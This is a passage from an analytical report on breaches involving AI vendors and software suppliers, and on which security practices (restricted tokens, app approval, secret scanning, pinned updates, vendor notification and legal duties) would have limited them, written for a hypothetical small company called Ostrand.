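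The comparison has the same weakness as the one for access controls. A company that uses AI throughout its security work probably also has more security staff, better records and a tested emergency plan, any of which could make a breach cheaper. "Automation" may also include a simple script that locks an account after too many failed logins. But good tools might stop most small breaches, leaving only the serious ones in the sample, and the study would then understate the benefit.

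Some saving is plausible, since AI agents greatly shortened Hugging Face's investigation. But the $1.93 million is an estimated difference between two groups of companies, and the firm that published it sells these tools. Ostrand shouldn't expect to save that much by buying one.

### Insurers' claims

Insurance claims are useful because insurers record what they paid or expect to pay. Verizon's study covers 69,683 US claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. The median loss was $83,000, while IBM's average is 60 times as high.

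Much of the gap comes from the difference between a median and an average. If nine companies lose $80,000 each and a tenth loses $10 million, the median is $80,000 and the average is more than $1 million. The research team says its own average would also run to seven figures, but it doesn't publish the number so that nobody can quote it out of context. IBM also includes lost business that an insurance policy may not cover, and its sample is global. The insurance figure is best read as a minimum, though it leaves out claims too small to result in a payment, which raises the median somewhat.

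The median cost is more informative for a company of Ostrand's size. Among businesses with revenue under $25 million, it was about $38,000, but the worst 2.5% of cases cost more than 7% of a year's revenue.

The median loss rose from about $60,000 in 2019 to about $110,000 in 2024, well ahead of inflation of around 23%. The increase was fairly steady, so it began before most companies had any generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports a sharper rise at the insurer Chubb, where the average claim from businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025. Employees' use of AI was growing quickly at the time, but so was the exploitation of software flaws. Neither set of claims separates companies that use AI from companies that don't.

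The claims do show that incidents involving suppliers can be expensive. The median loss was about $141,000 when a hosting or service provider's compromise affected its customers. It was about $253,000, three times the overall median, when the cause was malware or a crippling fault in a supplier's software. An AI vendor's breach could fall into either group.

Together these two groups make up only about 3% of the claims, while Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches. The two figures don't conflict, because the insurers' figure covers more years and uses much narrower categories. But suppliers can look like a minor problem or a huge one, depending on which figure someone cites.

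The companies behind the claims data have commercial interests too. CyberAcuView, which supplied it, was founded by large cyber insurers, and the study repeatedly suggests that companies check whether their policies cover enough. Verizon sells security services. These interests don't make the loss figures wrong, and a median loss as low as $83,000 is unlikely to frighten customers.

### What a study of adoption would need

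None of the figures from Verizon, IBM or the insurers isolates the effect of AI adoption on a company's chance of a breach. To measure that effect, researchers would have to include companies that had no breach, record when each company adopted AI, and compare its breaches before and after adoption with those of similar companies that had not adopted AI.

Insurers are probably in the best position to study how breach rates vary with AI adoption. They know about the policyholders who never make a claim, and they already ask about security when a company applies for cover or renews it. CyberAcuView's chief executive describes a scheme that matches those questions to 56 basic safeguards. If insurers also asked which AI tools a company had connected to its email, files and code, and when, they could compare claim rates with and without those connections.

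The study would have to be large to detect even a substantial increase in the chance of a breach, such as from 2% a year without AI to 3% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 3,800 companies that use AI and as many that don't. IBM's 602 companies would be far too few even if half of them had escaped a breach.

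Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters of the same size would still leave problems. Adopters may monitor their systems more closely and so find breaches that others miss. Many companies could not say when they adopted AI, because their employees started using it on their own. And since 45% of employees use it regularly, there may be few companies left where nobody does.

A company that uses no AI can be exposed by one that does. Attackers stole Cloudflare customers' API tokens through Drift, a chatbot Cloudflare used, regardless of whether those customers used AI themselves. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would record the losses of any customers that didn't use AI under non-adopters, making AI look safer than it was.

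## Which security practices would have limited these breaches

Individual attacks are a better guide to which security practices work than breach statistics, which are a poor one, because each attack took several steps and blocking any necessary step would have stopped it. The table lists the main cases. Entries in the last column are judgements about what would have happened under different security practices, and an asterisk marks those that rest on inference because the public account has a gap.

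| Case | Entry point | Credential used | Data reached | How it came to light | Earliest practice that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Database open to the internet | None | Chats, API keys | Wiz's scan | Requiring a login |
| Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | OAuth tokens | Customer records, support cases | Salesloft and Salesforce warned customers | Keeping secrets out of code* |
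| Klue | Forgotten GitHub token* | OAuth tokens | Sales records | Salesforce saw suspicious activity | Removing an unused credential* |
| Vercel | Infostealer at Context.ai* | One employee's OAuth token | Customers' environment variables | Not disclosed | Administrator approval of apps |
| LiteLLM, March | Poisoned security scanner | Publishing token | Credentials on users' machines | An installation crashed | Fixing the scanner's version |
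| Uber | Fireworks' systems* | The supplier's storage credentials | Driver's licences | The supplier told Uber | Tying the credentials to the supplier's network* |
| Cursor | Key held by Fireworks | That key, then others found in agent traces | Traces, support messages, source code | Cursor's monitoring | Tying the key to Fireworks' network* |
| Notion | Fireworks' systems | Not disclosed | Chat transcripts | Fireworks told Notion | Deleting the dataset after use* |
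| Moltbook | Missing access rules | The site's public key | Agents' tokens, private messages | Wiz and another researcher | Access rules on by default |
| Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email to an employee | None | None known | Researchers | Closing the route for sending data out |
| Binance | A fake employer's coding test | An engineer's deployment token | Funds, not customer data | An alert about large transfers | Running strangers' code on a disposable machine |
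| Hugging Face | Flaws in dataset processing | Tokens found online, then a server credential | Internal datasets, source code | The company's AI-assisted alerts | Revoking tokens exposed in public* |

The first Uber entry has an asterisk because Uber itself has not confirmed that the provider was Fireworks (Delgado, 2026, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*).

Only Cursor, Binance and Hugging Face are known to have found the intruder with their own monitoring, and Binance's alert came when money was already leaving. In the other cases where the means of discovery is known, the company learned of the breach from a supplier, a researcher or a stranger whose software had crashed.

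### Keys that work only from set networks

The Drift breach comes close to an experiment, because the attacker tried the same kind of stolen token on companies with different settings. According to *The Salesloft incident*, by the login software company Okta, someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access the company's Salesforce records. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. They matched the signs of the attack that Google had published. Cloudflare, whose support cases were stolen, later recommended the same restriction.

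Salesforce checks each request's address against a list of approved addresses, as well as checking the token, so a thief with a valid token must also connect from an approved address. The list has to be precise, because a rule that allowed all of AWS, the cloud company that Drift used, would have let in Cloudflare's intruder. Cloudflare found that the intruder first connected from an AWS address.

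Restricting access to approved addresses also fails if the attacker works from inside the supplier's network. At Klue, the attacker planted code in the service that connected to customers' systems, so requests from that service would have come from an approved address. It is unclear whether the restriction would have helped in the Uber and Cursor cases, because nobody has published where the intruder connected from.

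CyberScoop explains that many companies don't do this because setting the restrictions is slow manual work and needs help from every vendor in the chain. A vendor must have fixed addresses, publish them and warn customers before changing them. Ostrand could manage this for an inference provider but would probably struggle with a small start-up whose server addresses change often.

Another option is to make tokens sender-constrained, so that they are useless without the app's cryptographic key. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* repeats Okta's advice to use DPoP, one such method, along with address restrictions. The app signs each request with a private key that it never sends, so the app can move freely between servers. But both companies have to support DPoP, and a thief who copies the private key along with the token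 can still use the token.

### Narrow scopes, short lifetimes and less data

Limiting access reduces what an intruder can take, though it doesn't keep the intruder out. It worked most clearly with Uber's separate storage environment and partly with Cursor's read-only key. The clearest failure was Drift's access to Cloudflare's support cases.

Attackers exploited no software flaw in 83% of the incidents in which they gained higher privileges, according to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security checklists. The centre takes this as a sign that attackers often rely on excessive permissions, bad settings and stolen credentials. This fits the Hugging Face breach, in which one shared account with full administrator rights gave access to several groups of servers.

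Replacing secrets frequently gives only limited protection. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The attacker had spent about four and a half days in its Salesforce records before copying the cases. A weekly replacement at a random moment would have had a 4.5 ÷ 7, or about 65%, chance of falling within that period. But the copying took under four minutes, so an attacker who started immediately would almost certainly have finished before the next replacement. Replacement also doesn't help if the attacker is still inside the vendor's systems and can take the new secret.

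Delgado advises companies to delete copies they have stored for a vendor once the work is done. Uber's provider needed to see each licence to do its job, but that doesn't explain why images of so many licences were in storage at once. Deleting each image once the provider had finished with it might have spared some of the 149,346 people, though Uber hasn't said how long it kept the images.

### Approving connected apps and removing old ones

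Google and Microsoft let a company require an administrator's approval before an employee can connect an outside app. At Vercel, someone from the security team would then have reviewed the "Allow All" permissions before the employee could grant them. That person could have refused the request or asked for a version of the app with fewer permissions.

Requiring administrators to approve apps would not have stopped the Drift thefts. Entro Security's *Abusing OAuth at Scale* notes that customers' administrators had already approved the app, and that its tokens gave long-lived and very broad access. Entro sells protection for such tokens, but the point is hard to dispute. Administrators approve an app once, based on what they know at the time, and the vendor can have a breach years later.

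A company therefore also needs a current list of its connected apps. In a companion post, also called *The Salesloft incident*, Okta quotes an unnamed expert who says companies can't defend connected apps they can't list. The post adds that companies without such a list discovered their exposure only after the breach.

With the list, a company can remove what nobody uses, which probably would have prevented the Klue breach. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that accounts abused after infostealer infections or password-guessing were often old service accounts or belonged to people the company had only partly offboarded. These accounts often had no clear owner.

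It is hard to tell which connections are no longer needed. A "last used" date is unreliable because an abandoned app may still be active. Ostrand could instead ask each team twice a year to confirm which apps it still wants, and switch off any that nobody claims. If someone still needs one, an administrator can reconnect it.

### Redaction and secret scanning

Redaction removes secrets from data before a company shares it. Secret scanning looks for them in places where they shouldn't be, such as source code. The two use much the same software and miss the same secrets.

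Cloudflare's search of its stolen support cases combined known patterns with entropy, a measure of how random a string of characters looks. If pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the i-th distinct character, the entropy per character is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters typically scores about 4.8. The word "appointment" scores 2.9, so a threshold between the two separates them easily. But suppose the password to Ostrand's database is "Molar2026", which also scores 2.9. No threshold can catch this password without also flagging "appointment", so the software has to rely on other clues, such as the word "password" just before it.

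Redaction would have removed some of the credentials from Cursor's agent traces, perhaps including the ones the attacker used, but the traces would still have needed protection. McDermott Will & Schulte advises customers not to send passwords or keys through standard support channels, or to add another layer of encryption if they do. A developer with a broken website is unlikely to do either. A support form that detects keys and prompts the customer to remove them seems more practical.

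Scanning code for secrets might have stopped the Drift attack if, as seems likely, Salesloft's code contained a cloud credential. Cursor has since added scanning to all its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. But someone still has to revoke the secrets a scanner finds. Microsoft dismissed its scanner's alert about the link to 38 terabytes of data, and LiteLLM never revoked the master key it knew it had published.

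### Protection by default

At Vercel, the variables that developers had marked "sensitive" seem to have stayed safe, but this protection was off by default. Safe defaults protect customers who don't know the setting exists. They would also have helped with Moltbook's missing access rules and Grok's shared chats. They help much less when an approved supplier is breached, because the customer has deliberately given that supplier access. A default can also be so inconvenient that people switch it off or work around it. If Ostrand's developers can't look up a saved key, for example, one of them may keep a copy in a text file.

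### Pinned and delayed updates

A program often installs the newest version of each component it needs. Pinning keeps it on a chosen version, so a malicious release has no effect until someone chooses to install it. Pinning a safe version of its scanner would have protected LiteLLM in March. Some LiteLLM users were protected because they had pinned LiteLLM itself.

Companies can pin software by recording a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and rejecting any file that doesn't match. This is safer than pinning only a version number, because an attacker can sometimes replace the file behind that number, as happened with Cursor's copies of the Claude Code extension.

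Waiting a few days before installing new releases is easier to maintain than pinning dependencies to exact versions. A three-day wait, as PyPI suggests, would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases and probably Cursor's altered extension. The wait might not have stopped the extension if the software judged age by version number and the attacker had replaced an older version.

A reasonable objection is that a delay works only if other people don't wait. In March a user's crash exposed the malware in LiteLLM, and if everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later. Security companies also scan new packages automatically, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

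Making exceptions for urgent security fixes also takes work, because someone at Ostrand would have to read the notices.

### Alerts on valid credentials

At Uber the intruder's credentials were valid, so only unusual behaviour could have revealed the intrusion. Besides location and download volume, Delgado suggests watching for requests for data that the vendor doesn't normally touch. Location is a promising sign because in the vast majority of the account takeovers that Okta studied, the attacker connected from a network or service unusual for the real user. A location alert would also have given Cloudflare days of warning, rather than the minutes it would have had from an alert about the bulk export.

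Such alerts produce many false alarms. Suppose Ostrand's vendors open 10,000 sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 200. Someone has to read about 600 false alarms a year to find perhaps one intruder. Hugging Face's systems detected signs of the attack but rated them too low. An address restriction avoids this problem because it blocks the request without anyone having to read an alert. It can also block a legitimate vendor, but the vendor will usually report the problem.

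Alerts also depend on logs, and Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between two outside companies, such as Drift and Salesforce, can be difficult to obtain. A small company's subscription may not include them.

### What a SOC 2 report and a questionnaire can show

Many companies accept a vendor because it has a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

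Strictly, the report is an opinion, not a certificate. The vendor describes its own system, chooses what the report covers, and can leave out the controls of the cloud companies it depends on. In the second Fireworks intrusion, the attacker reached development machines through a cloud provider. A report limited to the live product would have given no evidence about the security of the cloud provider or those machines.

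Auditors also work from samples. If a vendor has 400 credentials, one of which belongs to an abandoned pilot, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 25 ÷ 400, or about 6%, chance of picking that one. Even an honest audit could therefore miss the kind of forgotten credential that seems to have led to Klue's breach. The accusations against Delve, the firm behind Context.ai's certifications, raise the further worry that some audits aren't honest.

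The full report is still worth reading because, unlike the badge on a vendor's website, it lists the tests that failed, the suppliers the audit did not cover and the controls that customers are expected to run themselves.

A questionnaire can go further if the questions are specific. Vercel could truthfully have answered yes to "Do you encrypt customers' secrets?" Klue could have said in good faith that it removed unused credentials, since it had forgotten this one. David suggests asking what an AI vendor holds and what else it can reach. Ostrand might put that to its inference provider as:

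- Which of our keys and datasets do you have, and when will you delete them?
- From which network addresses do you connect to our systems?
- Which of your own suppliers can reach our data?
- How many hours after finding an intruder will you tell us, even if you don't yet know what they took?

Ostrand can't verify most of the answers, but it can restrict a key to the addresses and write the hours into the contract. Those answers remain useful even if the vendor's security is worse than the vendor believes.

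### Would banning AI tools have helped?

A ban on unapproved tools could have prevented only some of these breaches. Notion and Cursor had chosen Fireworks themselves, so the ban would not have applied. LiteLLM could be installed as part of another program, and Cloudflare's customers lost tokens through a chatbot they had no say in. A ban would have helped most at Vercel, but only if Vercel had enforced it by blocking the connection.

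The usual argument against banning AI tools is that employees keep using them in secret, where the company can't see what they paste. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Samsung foresaw the problem and included a warning about employees' own devices in its 2023 ban, but none of the accounts of the ban include a figure for how many people ignored it.

Verizon found that about two-thirds of AI users on company devices have personal accounts, a figure often cited in the debate over AI bans. The figure shows that much AI use is outside companies' control, but not that bans caused this, because it combines companies that ban AI, companies with no policy and companies that offer an approved tool. A proper test would compare personal-account use before and after a ban with use at similar companies that had no ban.

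A ban on connecting unapproved apps to company email seems clearly worth having, because the company can enforce it by having Google or Microsoft refuse the connection. The company has no comparable way to stop someone from photographing a screen and asking a chatbot about it on a personal phone. Banning that is probably a mistake unless the company also provides a tool that does the same job, since employees would otherwise still need the help and their phones would be the easiest way to get it.

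### How quickly vendors gave warning

Once data has gone, the main thing a vendor can do for its customers is tell them. The delays varied widely:

| Vendor and customer | Vendor knew | Customer heard | Customer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust and its customers | 4 May 2026 | 5 May | – |
| Salesloft and Cloudflare | By 20 August 2025 | 23 August | 2 September |
| Fireworks and Uber | 6 October 2026 | 9 October | Notices dated 10 November |
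| Fireworks and Notion | 6 October, or 24 October if the later intrusion was responsible | 2 November | 9 November |
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | 8 or 9 November 2025 | Shortly afterwards, with the data on 25 November | 26 November |

Comparing Notion's wait of 27 days with Uber's three may be unfair, because Notion's wait was nine days if the intruder took its data on 24 October.

The first warning can also be wrong. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks took six days after its first notice to confirm which dataset was involved. Notion had already disconnected Fireworks by then, so the early warning was useful even though it was incomplete. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mixpanel alerted OpenAI soon after finding the intrusion, but OpenAI waited more than two weeks for the data that showed who was affected. OpenAI published its notice the day after receiving that data.

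Some early warnings will be false alarms, and customers may disconnect a service they need. Early warnings still seem worthwhile, because replacing a key unnecessarily wastes an afternoon, while a key that still works the day after the vendor finds an intruder can expose 149,346 people.

Customers can prepare for a warning by practicing how they would disconnect a vendor. Cloudflare disconnected every outside app from Salesforce, not just Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets. Cursor shut down more of its own services than the evidence required, which temporarily broke some features for its users. It would help Ostrand to know in advance whether its booking system still works without the inference provider.

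### Legal duties to notify

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Suppose one of Ostrand's clients is a clinic in Dublin. The clinic is the controller for its patients' messages, Ostrand is its processor, and the inference provider is a processor for Ostrand.

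If an intruder copies the messages, the provider must tell Ostrand, and Ostrand must tell the clinic, "without undue delay". The clinic then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. The EU data protection board treats the clinic as aware once its processor has informed it, so a slow provider doesn't use up the clinic's 72 hours but delays the warning to patients. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for processors, so the contract has to set one.

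The GDPR also requires a written contract with each processor. Ostrand needs the clinic's authorisation before it passes messages to the inference provider, and the provider needs authorisation for its own suppliers. These requirements at least produce a list of the companies involved, which Ostrand would otherwise struggle to compile.

Every US state has its own breach law. In California, a company that stores data for another must notify the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has had 30 days to tell the people affected, with extra time to establish the scope or to help the police. Uber's notice is dated 32 days after the provider's warning but, according to the dates in Deccan Chronicle, 28 days after Uber confirmed that the intruder had reached its data. Whether Uber met the deadline could depend on which date counts and whether the extra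 time applied.

State breach notification laws generally apply only to listed types of data, such as a name together with a driver's licence or Social Security number. Uber's images clearly qualify. Chat transcripts usually don't unless they contain listed data, and an API key for a company's cloud account generally doesn't either. State law may therefore not have required notification for many of the stolen credentials described here, however dangerous they were. A business that wants to be told about such thefts has to require notification in its contracts.

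### Official guidance on AI suppliers

*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad, advises organisations to hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software. It also advises them to be ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems. A 2025 guide to AI data security from CISA, the National Security Agency and others recommends classifying data, restricting access according to its sensitivity, masking what a system doesn't need and deleting data securely.

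In its *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024), the US standards agency, NIST, recommends ranking suppliers by importance, checking them before signing a contract, including them in emergency plans and planning for what happens after the contract ends. Of these, planning for the end of the contract would have been the relevant practice for Klue's abandoned pilot. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) also suggests keeping a list of approved AI providers and an inventory of every outside party with access to the organisation's content.

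This advice is sound but general. A company could follow all of it and still leave a token usable from anywhere. Okta, unlike Cloudflare, had restricted where its token could be used. The Center for Internet Security gives somewhat more concrete advice, recommending a second login factor, the removal of inactive accounts and security terms in vendors' contracts.

NIST's ranking is probably the most useful part for a company of 80 people, which can't examine every vendor closely. Ostrand would start with the inference provider, because it receives patients' messages all day, and then examine the meeting assistant, whose token gives access to a mailbox.
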